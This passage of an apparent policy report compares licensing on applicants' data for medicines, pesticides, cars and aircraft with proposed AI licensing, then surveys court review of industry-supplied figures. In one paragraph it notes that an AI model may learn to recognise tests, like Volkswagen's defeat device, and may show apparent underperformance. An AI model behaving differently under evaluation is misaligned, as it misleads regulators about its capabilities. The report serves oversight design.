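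Assessors are also scarce. The EU code allows for this by making an exception for developers that can't find a qualified evaluator. The July text introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives also allows for it, by giving very large developers up to a year to hire an IVO after the department licenses the first one with room for a client. If no organisation qualified, the duty would never begin. The bill would also require the government to report yearly on how many IVOs exist, whether they can meet demand and how independent they are.

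Supporters can reply that waiting for a mature verification industry could mean waiting forever, because few people will build a verification company before the law gives it customers and access to data. Under the FRONTIER Act, IVOs would have to keep their methods up to date, and the department would have to revoke a licence if the methods became obsolete. China's standard shows that a government can write numeric tests and apply them to a new technology, even if the tests are crude. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's SI Force, without waiting for a statute, has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

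This reply is persuasive for audits and disclosure, because an imperfect audit still gives officials more information than no audit. It is weaker for a licensing scheme like the MONITOR Act's, in which an official must approve or refuse every model. That official can't wait for better methods, and would have to delay useful models or approve them on weak evidence. The emergency powers in the FRONTIER Act depend less on good metrics, because the secretary could issue a provisional order on other evidence, such as a reported attack. The June suspension shows that governments will make these decisions without good metrics if they have to.

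Building the system carefully would cause serious delay. If the Commerce Department took the full 180 days to write its IVO rules and then licensed an IVO at once, the largest developers could wait until about eighteen months after enactment to hire one. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would also not take effect for eighteen months, though its emergency orders would be available almost immediately. If time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would grow 32-fold in that time, and many of the tests legislators have in mind today would be saturated before anyone had to use them.

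## How medicines, pesticides, cars and aircraft are licensed on applicants' data

Licensing officials in other industries also rely on tests that the applicant pays for and often runs. Drug companies give the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the results of their own trials, and pesticide makers give the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) the results of their own animal tests. Making applicants test their own products spares taxpayers the cost, and the applicant usually knows the product best. Relying on developers' figures would therefore be quite normal for an AI regulator, but regulators in these other industries generally control more of the testing, and see more of the records, than AI regulators do.

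| US system | Who designs the main tests | Who runs them | What the regulator receives | How it re-checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicines | The company, often after agreeing the plan with the FDA | The company or a contractor, at hospitals and clinics | Full reports and data on each patient | Reanalysis and site inspections |
| Pesticides | The EPA, through published guidelines | The company or a contract laboratory | Study reports with data on individual animals | Scientific review and laboratory inspections |
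| Car emissions and fuel economy | The EPA, through a fixed laboratory test | The manufacturer | Results and vehicle settings | Repeat tests on some models |
| Aircraft | The manufacturer, under a plan agreed with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | The manufacturer | Selected reports and analyses | Review of selected items and flights by FAA pilots |

### Medicines

A drug company designs its own trials, but it must send the FDA the protocol, or written plan, for each trial before starting it. For the most important trials, it can also ask the agency to agree to the design. Under FDA's *Special Protocol Assessment* (2018), an agreement covers matters such as which patients may enter, the doses, the endpoints (the outcomes that count as success) and the planned analyses. The review takes 45 days. Trials that have already begun don't qualify, because a company that had seen early results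 could pick an endpoint to suit them. An agreement doesn't guarantee approval, but the FDA commits not to change the agreed elements unless a substantial scientific issue emerges.

The FDA used that exception against the drug company Amarin. In 2009 the two sides agreed on a trial of Vascepa, a drug that lowers triglycerides, a type of fat in the blood. The trial met its endpoint, but FDA Law Blog's *FDA Revises Guidance on Special Protocol Assessments, Attempts to Reduce Uncertainty* recounts that the agency withdrew the agreement at a late stage. By then, other trials had raised doubts about whether lowering triglycerides prevented heart attacks. This was a problem of construct validity, because the drug clearly lowered triglycerides but that might not matter to patients. A larger trial that counted heart attacks and strokes directly later succeeded, and the FDA approved a wider use in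 2019. A fixed protocol stops the applicant from changing the endpoint, but the regulator needs some way to drop an endpoint that turns out to be wrong.

The FDA also requires data on each patient, so its reviewers can run their own analyses instead of relying on the company's averages. *Reviews Complete and Acceptable?*, an archived page from an FDA handbook, explains that a reviewer who disagrees with the company about which patients to count may define the groups differently and analyze the drug's effectiveness again. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, quotes experts who found a pattern of trials that met their main endpoints but in which the FDA's own analysis revealed critical risks or flawed methods. They concluded that ordinary peer review is not strict enough for complex raw data. An official reading an AI developer's system card is unlikely to catch such problems if journal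 reviewers miss them.

Japanese and Chinese regulators also require these datasets, according to Busa, who writes for the clinical data society PHUSE, but the European Medicines Agency (EMA) traditionally has not. EMA notes that EU regulators can already ask for the data, and a proposed reform would make companies submit them with every first application. EMA's *Follow-up on the clinical study data pilot* (2025) estimates that the new law will take effect in 2028 or later. Europe has licensed medicines for decades without routinely receiving raw data, so the power to demand them may be enough at first. However, Busa reports that assessors who had the datasets in a pilot understood the results better and asked companies fewer questions.

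FDA inspectors visit some trial sites to compare the submitted data with patients' records, because a dataset can be internally consistent and still be false. The US health department's inspector general estimated that the agency had inspected only about 1% of sites between 2000 and 2005. In 2002 inspectors found that a doctor who had enrolled about 400 people in a safety study of the antibiotic Ketek had fabricated data, and she later went to prison. But the FDA presented the study to its outside advisers without telling them about the fraud. It approved the drug in 2004, saying it had relied on other evidence.

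The best evidence for requiring companies to hand over every result comes from antidepressants. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner et al., 2008) compared the FDA's files on 74 trials of 12 drugs with what journals had published. The FDA considered 38 of the trials (51%) positive, and journals published 37 of those. Of the other 36, 22 were never published and 11 were published in a form that, in the researchers' opinion, made them look successful. As a result, 48 of the 51 published trials (94%) appeared positive. The published results made the drugs look 32% more effective overall than the FDA's data did, and the overstatement for individual drugs ranged from 11% to 69%.

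Companies could produce most of this distortion without inventing any data. Turner and colleagues couldn't tell whether companies had held papers back or journals had rejected them. The FDA had all the results because a company must report every mid-stage and late-stage trial to win approval. An AI developer's system card is more like the published papers than the FDA's files, since the developer decides which results to include.

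Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison for 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. Journals had accurately reported 47% of the unsuccessful trials, up from 11% for the older drugs. The published effect was 0.29 on a standard scale, against 0.24 in the FDA's data, an overstatement of 0.05 compared with 0.10 for the older drugs. As a share of the FDA figure, the overstatement fell less, from about 32% to 21%. It disappeared when the researchers counted only doses that the FDA had clearly approved. A 2007 law requiring companies to register trials and report results probably helped, but enforcement was lax, and the government had left more than $5 billion in accrued fines uncollected.

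Vilazodone, one of the newer drugs, shows that a regulator that receives every trial result still needs a rule for how many failures are too many. The FDA approved it with two successful trials and five unsuccessful ones. If each trial of an ineffective drug had a 2.5% chance of success, at least two of seven trials would succeed 1.2% of the time, about twenty times as often as two out of two. The FDA may have had good reason to discount the failures, since three of the five tested only doses below the 40 mg used in the successful trials.

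Senior officials can also overrule reviewers' concerns about the evidence. FDA reviewers flagged insufficient and conflicting data on Elevidys, a gene therapy for a muscle-wasting disease. PharmaVoice reports that Peter Marks, who ran the responsible part of the agency, overruled them twice, citing the need for flexibility with rare diseases. A teenage patient died after treatment in March 2025. The death made overruling the reviewers much harder to defend, but it doesn't settle whether the drug works, which was a large part of the dispute.

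### Pesticides

A pesticide company has less freedom than a drug company in designing its safety studies, because the EPA's guidelines specify details such as the species, the number of animals and the length of exposure. The company does the study itself or pays a laboratory to do it. In the 1970s, regulators received a finished report and rarely checked the data behind it.

At its height, Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories in Illinois did more than a third of American toxicology testing, for both drug makers and pesticide companies. In 1976 an FDA scientist, Adrian Gross, checked one of its rat studies and found that the laboratory's records did not support the report. Investigators later established that staff had replaced dead animals without recording it and had reported results of tests that nobody performed. Officials who audited the laboratory's studies judged roughly 70% of them invalid.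 A jury convicted three former managers of fraud in 1983.

Manufacturers needed years to replace the invalid studies because a long-term rat study takes about two years. Most of the products stayed on sale in the meantime. The fraud also affected many companies because they had all used the same laboratory. Something similar could happen in AI if most developers hired the same few evaluators.

The FDA responded with rules on good laboratory practice, which took effect in 1979, and the EPA issued its own in 1983. The rules mainly govern how studies are run and recorded, rather than the science of toxicology. They require an approved protocol, one named scientist responsible for the whole study, and a quality assurance unit independent of the people doing the work. Staff must record data promptly, and any correction must leave the original entry readable. The laboratory must keep its raw data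 and specimens and let inspectors examine them. The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, adopted similar principles in 1981 so that its members could accept each other's studies.

These rules can't make up for a test that is too small to detect a harm reliably. Suppose a pesticide causes an extra tumour in 1 of every 100 rats. A study that exposes 50 rats has only about a 40% chance of producing even one such tumour, however carefully the laboratory keeps its records. The EPA can partly compensate for this after approval, because companies must report evidence of harm they learn about later and the agency reviews each pesticide at least every 15 years.

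Regulators also oversee some products before they are sold. A company generally needs an experimental permit to try a new pesticide on more than ten acres. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) uses pesticides, new chemicals and dangerous biological agents as models for governing AI systems that companies use internally before release. It says these three resemble AI more than aircraft or test reactors do, because their harms can spread widely and are difficult to undo. That is a good reason to look beyond medicines, since a failed drug trial mostly harms its participants.

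### Cars

The United States regulates a car's crash safety and its pollution differently. For crash safety, the manufacturer certifies that the car meets federal standards and starts selling it. The government later buys some cars to test them. For pollution, the manufacturer needs a certificate from the EPA before it can sell the car. Both systems rely mostly on the manufacturer's results, but only the pollution rules let an official keep a car off the market because those results are inadequate.

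In the emissions and fuel-economy test, the car follows a fixed pattern of speeds on laboratory rollers. The EPA repeats about 15% to 20% of manufacturers' fuel-economy tests. If it chose 15% at random, a company that misreported ten models would have about an 80% chance of having at least one of them retested.

However, a repeat test can carry over the applicant's error if it uses the applicant's data. The test rollers have to reproduce the resistance a car meets from air and tyres. The manufacturer measures this resistance by letting the car coast on a track and timing how quickly it slows, and the EPA normally set its own rollers using the manufacturer's figure. Hyundai's and Kia's figures were too low, so their cars would have looked too fuel-efficient in the EPA's laboratory as well as their own. After drivers complained about their fuel use, the EPA did its own coasting tests. In November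 2012 the companies lowered the ratings of about 900,000 cars already sold, mostly by one or two miles per gallon.

The US government alleged that Hyundai and Kia had chosen favourable results from many tests instead of averaging them, the same kind of selective reporting that Singh and colleagues found on Chatbot Arena. In 2014 the companies agreed to pay $100 million and give up emissions credits worth more than $200 million, without admitting liability. The total came to at least $250 for each of the roughly 1.2 million cars covered.

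Volkswagen fitted its diesel cars with software that cheated the laboratory test. The software used signals such as speed and steering to detect when a car was on rollers, then switched the pollution controls fully on. On the road it turned them down. The EPA could not have exposed this by repeating its standard test. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit group, paid researchers at West Virginia University to fit portable instruments to three diesels and drive them in California. The researchers reported in 2014 that a Volkswagen Jetta and a Passat, both of which had passed in the laboratory, emitted 15 to 35 times and 5 to 20 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, respectively.

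When regulators questioned Volkswagen about cars they had already certified, it blamed technical faults for more than a year. It admitted the deception in September 2015, only after regulators refused to certify its 2016 diesels until it explained the results. In 2016 the company agreed to a US settlement worth up to $14.7 billion for nearly 500,000 cars, or about $30,000 a car. Two of its employees later received American prison sentences.

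### Aircraft

*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) explains that the FAA first approves an aircraft's design and then separately approves its production. The agency has never had enough engineers to check everything, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to act on its behalf. These employees know the aircraft well, but the company pays them. The arrangement had a very good safety record until two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

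MCAS, software that could push the aircraft's nose down in response to a single sensor, contributed to both Boeing 737 MAX crashes. During development, Boeing increased how far MCAS could move part of the tail at one time from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, but did not send the FAA an updated safety analysis. The US transport department's inspector general found that the FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change but key certification engineers did not. An international review panel concluded that the documents Boeing gave the FAA did not include an evaluation of MCAS as a complete system. Officials who see only selected parts of a safety argument may approve each one without seeing how they work together.

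Brundage and colleagues report in *Frontier AI Auditing* that Boeing had certified 96% of the aircraft's parts itself, that 39% of the employees acting for the FAA perceived "undue pressure" from management, and that 29% feared consequences if they raised safety concerns. The survey answers are more worrying than the 96%, because a company could competently certify nearly all of an aircraft's parts if its engineers felt free to object. A 2020 law limited self-certification of the most critical systems and strengthened whistleblower protections.

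Monitoring after approval also failed. After the first crash, the FAA told pilots how to respond to the fault and estimated that, without a fix, the design could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. It left the aircraft in service while Boeing worked on the software, and the second crash came about three months after that estimate. In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge that it had deceived the FAA about MCAS. About a tenth of that was a criminal fine, and most of the rest compensated airlines.

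Aviation's software rules rely heavily on documentation, and *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) recommends them as a model for AI. It cites DO-178C, a standard under which manufacturers link each software requirement to the code and tests that cover it. Such records would make an AI developer's claims much easier to check. But officials also need to ask whether the requirements are right, because MCAS, the flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX, did what its designers had specified, and the specification was dangerous.

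### Applying these safeguards to AI

An AI regulator could fairly easily copy the idea of a protocol fixed in advance. The developer would file its choice of model version, tasks, elicitation and analysis before the official test, and the regulator would then expect a result for everything in the plan. This safeguard is weaker for AI because a developer can run a benchmark ten times in private and then file the plan that gave the best result. No drug company could secretly do that with trials the size of the newer antidepressant trials, which had a median of about 440 patients.

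Fresh or secret tasks would make rehearsal less useful. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested secrecy by simulating six developers. When evaluators withheld a benchmark's questions and scoring weights, the gap between scores and users' satisfaction narrowed on most benchmarks but widened on a few. They present the simulation as a source of hypotheses, so it is weak evidence about real companies, but it suggests that regulators should check whether a secret test still measures what users or officials care about.

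AI practice is a long way behind medicines regulation in providing raw data. The nearest equivalent of a patient's record is the full log of one test run, including the prompts, the model's output and the scores. The EU's code of practice asks for as few as five examples from each evaluation. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) found in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators often get days instead of weeks, and can usually query a model but not see its internal workings. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5, whereas METR had eleven weeks at Anthropic.

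Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access. At the highest, evaluators could examine a model's internal activity, retrain it for testing and see comprehensive information about how the developer made it. They think this may suit cases where deployment depends on the results, which would include most licensing decisions. Developers rightly worry that deep access could expose trade secrets or help someone steal the model. Other industries manage this risk with secure reading rooms, temporary accounts and limits on what each inspector can see, and drug regulators already handle confidential manufacturing details.

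Benchmarks are easy to repeat, which helps the regulator as well as the applicant. The FDA can't repeat a trial on hundreds of patients, so it relies on the company's records. An AI regulator with access to the model could repeat every benchmark in an application, whereas the EPA repeats fewer than a fifth of fuel-economy tests. The AI regulator should also do its own elicitation, because using a weak set-up from the developer would lower the official score too, much as Hyundai's coasting figures would have misled the EPA's laboratory.

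Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to recognise a test, but an AI model may learn to do so without anyone intending it. A regulator could vary the test conditions and compare the results with the model's behaviour in ordinary use. Charnock and colleagues say that reading a model's chain of thought can help evaluators tell a refusal or apparent underperformance from a real limit on its ability. This works only if the written reasoning reflects what the model is doing, so it can't replace observation of real use.

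Penalties for AI developers, such as the $1 million per violation under California's SB 53, are still much smaller than Volkswagen's. An easier way to make somebody answerable is to name one person as responsible for each study, as good laboratory practice does. If an AI developer had to do this for every test in an application, an inspector would know whom to question about a missing result, and that person would have a strong reason to keep the records.

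Monitoring after approval could be easier for AI than for any of these products, at least when a model runs on the developer's servers. The developer can then watch for misuse across nearly all of the model's traffic, whereas a car maker doesn't see every journey. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to an AI system can make an audit's conclusions misleading within days or weeks, so they want those conclusions to lapse automatically when a key assumption stops being true. A licence could work the same way, with the developer listing the conditions that would end it.

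### How far the comparison holds

Public figures who discuss AI licensing usually compare it to the approval of medicines. In May 2026, Kevin Hassett called for proof of safety before release, "just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). By July, Sriram Krishnan, the outgoing White House adviser on AI, had ruled out formal licensing, according to PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026). Shibu's *The ‘Godfather of AI’ Wants an FDA-Style Approval Process* (2026) reports that the computer scientist and Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton revived the idea of FDA-style approval in October.

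Hinton said that satisfying the FDA costs about a billion dollars and that AI companies should face at least that sort of requirement, according to IT之家's *“AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (2026). A high cost discourages applicants who know their product will probably fail. But drug trials are informative because they follow many patients for a long time, which is also why they are expensive. An AI company could spend a billion dollars on testing and learn very little if the tests measured the wrong thing.

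The most serious objection to the comparison is that people still disagree about what to measure in AI, which is partly why Dave and colleagues call clinical trials and aviation imperfect analogies. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) notes that aviation has an agreed target of less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, while no major jurisdiction has set an acceptable failure rate for high-risk AI, and most AI standards cover a company's processes instead of its results.

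Even with an agreed failure rate, AI developers would struggle to show that they had met it. Proving directly that an aircraft meets aviation's target would take about three billion flight hours without a catastrophic failure, so engineers calculate the risk from the known failure rates of parts and the number of backups. Nobody knows how to divide an AI model into parts with known failure rates. People also try to defeat an AI model's safeguards, so past failure rates are a poor guide to future ones. Brundage and colleagues therefore draw on penetration testing, in which hired experts attack a computer system to look for unexpected weaknesses.

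Unsettled science is a weaker reason to delay rules on records. The FDA and EPA could require laboratories to keep raw data without first resolving every argument about how well rat studies predict human cancer. An AI regulator could likewise require complete logs, a named responsible person and advance notice of tests while researchers still argued about benchmarks. These requirements would make invented and selectively reported figures easier to catch, though they would not show that a model was safe.

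Rapid AI progress makes it difficult to review each test protocol separately. At METR's latest pace, AI time horizons grow by about a third during the 45 days the FDA takes to review one protocol. Cars are a more useful comparison here than medicines, because manufacturers certify their models every year with a test the EPA has already defined. An AI regulator could approve the test procedure once and apply it to each new model, but it would have to replace the tasks far more often than the EPA changes its driving patterns.

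When products change quickly, companies also have an incentive to present a new one as a small update. Boeing had the 737 MAX certified as an amendment to a design that the FAA first approved in 1967, which let it avoid some newer requirements. The EU's exemption for AI models that are "similarly safe or safer" compared with an earlier one could have the same effect. To prevent a series of small changes from escaping scrutiny, a regulator could require a full review after a fixed number of exempted models.

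*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes introducing licensing in stages. Developers would first share the results of their own safety tests, and independent bodies would later test the models as well. Eventually, regulators could decide whether a model is released, and could ask for more tests, stronger safeguards or further training if the evidence was inadequate. Medicine licensing also developed gradually, but mostly in response to disasters. Brundage and colleagues note that the United States required approval before sale only after a poisonous medicine killed over 100 people in 1937, and required proof of effectiveness after the thalidomide tragedy.

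The Cato Institute (2026) objects that an FDA for AI would probably punish companies that the government disliked, and sees a particular risk of retaliation because people use AI to express themselves. Senior officials can also override their staff in an applicant's favour, as happened with Elevidys. The FDA partly remedies both problems by publishing its reviewers' reports on the drugs it approves. Turner's team used those reports to find what the journals had left out. The US government has so far published no equivalent for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6.

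## How courts review technical figures supplied by industry

A company that loses a licensing decision can usually ask a court to overturn it, and so can people who think a regulator has approved something dangerous. American judges have reviewed decisions based on industry data for more than fifty years, mostly in cases about pollution, pesticides and nuclear power. They ask whether the agency had good reasons for relying on the figures, and generally let the agency judge whether the figures are right.

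Different rules apply when someone sues a developer for causing harm. The judge decides whether either side may use a published metric as evidence, and the judge or jury decides what it proves.

### Review for arbitrary decisions

Under the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs most US agencies, a court must set aside a decision that is "arbitrary" or "capricious". The agency must show that it considered the relevant factors and that its choice followed rationally from the facts it found. The court normally looks only at the evidence the agency had at the time, and the agency's lawyers can't defend the decision with reasons the agency never gave. Some statutes, including the pesticide law, require "substantial evidence", which is generally a somewhat stricter test but still requires less proof than the balance of probabilities needed to win a civil trial.

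This law does not stop an agency from relying on an applicant's own figures. The pesticide statute requires companies to submit their tests, so a regulator that refused to read them would be ignoring evidence Congress told it to use. When agencies lose these cases, it is usually because of how they used the figures.

### Company tests against an official forecast

In *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), the D.C. Circuit favored car makers' test results over the EPA's prediction. Congress had ordered a 90% cut in two pollutants from 1975 cars, but allowed a one-year delay if manufacturers could establish that the technology was not available. International Harvester, Ford, General Motors and Chrysler wanted the delay, so poor test results helped them. The EPA had data on 500 test vehicles, most of them run by car makers, and only one had met the limits. The agency complained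 that the companies seldom explained their adjustments or repeated tests that gave odd results. It then adjusted the data itself, calculated that the companies could comply, and refused the delay.

The calculation was simple:

emissions at 50,000 miles = emissions at 4,000 miles × deterioration factor

For one Chrysler car, the EPA started from 0.27 grams of hydrocarbons per mile and multiplied by 0.67 to adjust for aging, which gave 0.18, well below the limit of 0.41. The EPA assumed that owners would replace the catalytic converter once, but by using a factor below one it was still predicting that the car would get cleaner with age. The National Academy of Sciences, which Congress had asked for an independent study, had used a factor of 2.5. With that factor, the same car would emit about 0.68 grams per mile, far over the limit. The EPA had no suitable General Motors test cars, so it combined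 a GM engine's emissions with the performance of catalysts that companies had tested mainly on Fords.

The court held that the car makers had to produce test data because they had it. The EPA then had to justify the method it used to overcome their results, and it failed to do so. It never explained where a 10% allowance for lead in petrol came from. It also gave no margin of error for its predictions, although the Academy had put the error in the manufacturers' data alone at 20% to 30%. The court sent the decision back, and in April 1973 the EPA granted the delay with interim limits.

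An AI regulator could easily make the same mistake. Suppose it suspects weak elicitation and adds ten points to a developer's hacking score to compensate. A court following this case would ask how the regulator chose that number. The regulator would be in a much stronger position if it had run its own tests, or if the developer had refused a request for more data. The judges noted that the EPA had not specifically asked the car makers for more data.

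The judges also accepted the car makers' test results, even though the companies had an obvious motive to report poor results and the Justice Department had sued the four largest manufacturers in 1969 for allegedly conspiring to delay pollution controls. General suspicion is therefore unlikely to be enough, so a regulator that distrusts an applicant's incentives should look for a specific flaw in the tests.

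The EPA bore this burden partly because the court thought wrongly granting a one-year delay would add a modest amount of pollution, while wrongly refusing it could disrupt a huge industry and hurt Ford, which was ahead of its rivals. For an AI model that anyone can download, wrongly granting a licence could be the worse error, so the same reasoning might favour the regulator.

Chief Judge David Bazelon agreed with the result but thought judges were not competent to assess "dynamometer extrapolations". He wanted courts to make agencies let informed opponents challenge their methods. His approach has some appeal for AI, since few judges could tell a good scaffold from a bad one. But the Supreme Court ruled in 1978 that courts generally can't make agencies follow procedures beyond those in the statute. A legislature that wants rival experts to question each other about metrics would have to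 write that into the licensing law.

### Evidence that only the agency has seen

Later in 1973 the same court decided *Portland Cement Association v. Ruckelshaus*, which concerned the government's own tests. The EPA had limited new cement plants to 0.30 pounds of dust per ton of raw material, citing among other things a test in which a Pennsylvania plant emitted 0.202 pounds. It released the details of the test about four months after adopting the limit. An engineer who analysed them for a cement company calculated that the correct figure was about 0.404 pounds, which was above the limit the test was cited to support. The EPA did not answer him. The court sent the case back for the agency to reply, and said that agencies should not base rules on data that, to a critical degree, only they know.

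The court also protected agencies from trivial objections by requiring critics to explain why an alleged mistake might change the result. Unlike a complaint about a misprinted date, METR's complaint that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no" would probably pass this test, because the error made the experts look unanimous.

If Congress made the unpublished August framework compulsory and agencies enforced its thresholds as ordinary rules, developers could complain that they had never been able to check the tests behind those thresholds. The government could fairly point out that agencies can keep classified evidence out of the public file, and that *Portland Cement* was about an industry-wide rule, not a licence for one company.

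The disclosure rule is also contested. In 2008 the same appeals court held that the Federal Communications Commission should have released the parts it had redacted from staff studies it relied on. Brett Kavanaugh, then a judge on that court and now on the Supreme Court, objected that the rule has no basis in the text of the statute. A licensing law would be safer if it specified which test results officials must disclose, and to whom.

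### Weak studies and inconclusive results

The Ninth Circuit's *Pollinator Stewardship Council v. U.S. E.P.A.* (2015) is probably the most useful precedent for capability tests, because the judges closely examined how the applicant ran its studies. The applicant, Dow, wanted approval for sulfoxaflor, an insecticide that is very toxic to bees. The EPA required further study whenever bees' expected exposure exceeded 0.4 times the dose that kills half of them. The first estimate for bees eating contaminated food was 83 times that dose.

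Dow submitted six studies in which bee colonies fed on treated crops inside tunnels. Most applications were well below the maximum rate Dow had proposed, some as low as 3% of it. In the two studies with the best data on young bees, 56% and 65% of the young failed to develop even in tunnels without the insecticide, so it was impossible to tell what effect the insecticide had. In January 2013 the EPA said it needed more studies. Less than seven months later, it approved the product without them, at a lower maximum rate.

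The EPA and Dow argued that because the studies were inconclusive about the risk to bees, they proved the product caused no unreasonable harm. The court replied that "neither logic nor precedent can sustain this position". The EPA also argued that the lower dose was close enough to its safety threshold, since in one study only 2 of 66 nectar samples and 1 of 66 pollen samples exceeded the threshold. The court held that the EPA had to follow the threshold it had chosen, even if it now thought that threshold too cautious. The court cancelled the approval because leaving the product on sale risked more environmental harm than removing it.

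If a developer tests its model with a weak scaffold and a small computing budget, the score may understate what the model can do. A low score from such a test would be poor support for an official finding that the model is not dangerous. If a rule required an outside evaluation for models above a certain score, the regulator couldn't waive the evaluation because a model was only slightly over. Any allowance for sampling error would already have to be in the rule.

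After losing the case, the EPA approved sulfoxaflor again in 2016 for limited uses, without the studies the court had ordered, and then unconditionally in 2019, according to the Ninth Circuit's *Center for Food Safety v. Regan* (2022). In 2022 the court found that the agency had broken the law on endangered species, but this time it left the approval in place. By then the dispute was more than nine years old, and in that time an AI developer would have replaced the model in question many times.

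### Predictions at the frontier of science

Courts defer more to an agency when it has to predict something that nobody can yet test. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric Co. v. NRDC* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court reviewed a Nuclear Regulatory Commission rule requiring licensing boards to assume that buried nuclear waste would never leak. The commission admitted that this was uncertain because water might get into the storage site. An appeals court had found the assumption arbitrary because it kept that uncertainty from affecting any licensing decision. The Supreme Court reversed without dissent.

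The justices gave weight to the assumption's limited purpose, which was to estimate the environmental effects of individual reactors, not to choose a disposal site. They also considered that other entries in the same table deliberately overstated effects, for example by assuming that all the radioactive gases in the fuel would escape before the store was sealed. Finally, the commission was making predictions in its own field "at the frontiers of science", where a court "must generally be at its most deferential".

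An AI regulator could cite this case to defend its judgement of how well a safeguard will withstand future attacks. Its defence would be strongest if, like the commission, it published the uncertainty and offset an optimistic figure with cautious ones elsewhere. The commission had also held long hearings and written three staff studies. An official who copied a developer's 99% block rate into a decision would have done none of this, and courts defer to the agency's expertise, not the applicant's. The United States still has no permanent store for waste from its power reactors, so nobody has been able to test the commission's prediction.

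The Supreme Court was just as deferential in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), a dispute about the environmental review of an 88-mile railway in Utah. Crowell & Moring's *Supreme Court Emphasizes Agency Deference in NEPA Review* (2025) quotes the majority as summing up the main principle in such cases in one word, "Deference". Dykema's *Supreme Court Calls for Judicial Deference to Agencies' Factual Findings* reports that all eight justices who took part agreed that the lower court had deferred too little.

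Courts may defer less to an agency if its decision also restricts constitutional rights. *Super Deference and Heightened Scrutiny* (Adler, 2021) examines this conflict. A developer could argue that blocking its model restricts speech. If a court agreed, it might demand much better evidence than it would in a pesticide case.

### What Loper Bright changed

In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court ended a forty-year-old rule that courts should accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Judges now decide for themselves what a statute means. They still review an agency's factual findings and policy choices deferentially, and Congress can still let an agency fill in the details of a law.

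Suppose a future law restricts models with "dangerous cyber capabilities", and an agency decides that this covers any model that passes 45% of a set of hacking tasks. If a developer sued, the court would decide for itself what the phrase means, unless the law had left the definition to the agency. The court would defer much more to the agency on whether the tasks were suitable and whether the model had passed 45% of them. Legislators could therefore avoid much litigation by expressly authorising the agency to choose the metric and set the threshold.

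### The exemption for export controls

Most of this protection disappears when the government uses export controls, as it did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts decisions made under it from the Administrative Procedure Act's rules on public comment and from court review for arbitrariness. Anthropic could not have won just by proving that the Commerce Department had misread Amazon's report or ignored what other models could do, and *Pollinator Stewardship*, the precedent that would have helped the company most, would not have applied.

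A company can still argue that the department exceeded its legal powers. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), the federal appeals court in Washington let a Chinese textile company make that argument about its place on an export blacklist, but found that it would probably fail. In 2025 the Supreme Court called such claims "essentially a Hail Mary pass". A company could use this route to argue that export law doesn't cover remote use of a model, but it would have to show a clear breach of the statute, not just a better reading of it than the department's.

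A constitutional claim might at least get a company more information. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), the president ordered a Chinese-owned company to sell its wind farm projects on national security grounds. The D.C. Circuit held that the company had a right to see the unclassified evidence and answer it, although courts could not review the president's decision itself. Anthropic, which said it had received only verbal evidence, could have made a similar argument. Winning would have given it a chance to respond, but it might still not have gotten its models back.

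Customers and rivals would find the order harder to challenge than the company that receives it. Just Security notes that such letters are private, so outsiders may not know exactly what to challenge. An informal request, like the one about GPT-5.6, is probably even harder to take to court, because judges normally need a final decision to review.

### A contrast with EU courts

EU courts also leave scientific judgements mainly to officials. They look for a "manifest error of assessment", which includes checking that the evidence was accurate, reliable and reasonably complete. This can involve examining calculations in detail. In 2022 the EU's General Court annulled a decision to classify some powdered titanium dioxide, a white pigment, as a suspected cause of cancer. The expert committee had relied on a rat study and estimated how full of particles the rats' lungs had become. It used the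 density of single particles, although particles clump together and take up more room. The EU's highest court upheld the annulment in August 2025.

An American court following *Baltimore Gas* might well have left that calculation to the scientists, though one following *International Harvester* might not. The two systems therefore differ in degree. EU judges will have much more power over penalties, because the AI Act lets them cancel, reduce or increase fines the Commission imposes on developers of general-purpose models.

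### Using a metric as evidence in a lawsuit

In an ordinary lawsuit, there is no agency decision to review. A party that wants to use a metric as proof must show that it is admissible under the rules of evidence, and how hard that is depends on who offers it.

A company's published figures are easier to get admitted as evidence when a plaintiff offers them against the company. Courts normally exclude hearsay, which is a statement made outside court and offered to prove that it is true. Under the federal rules of evidence, however, a company's own statement is not hearsay when its opponent offers it. The plaintiff does not have to show that the statement was reliable, or that it looked damaging when the company made it. If a developer publishes a high hacking score for a model that later breaks into someone's computers, the victim can offer the score as evidence of what the developer knew.

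Since an amendment in December 2023, the federal rules of evidence have clearly allowed a party to add the rest of a statement when an opponent quotes a misleading part of it, even if the rest would otherwise be hearsay. If a plaintiff quoted Anthropic's eightfold increase in code output, for example, the company could probably introduce its warning that this figure overstated its productivity gain.

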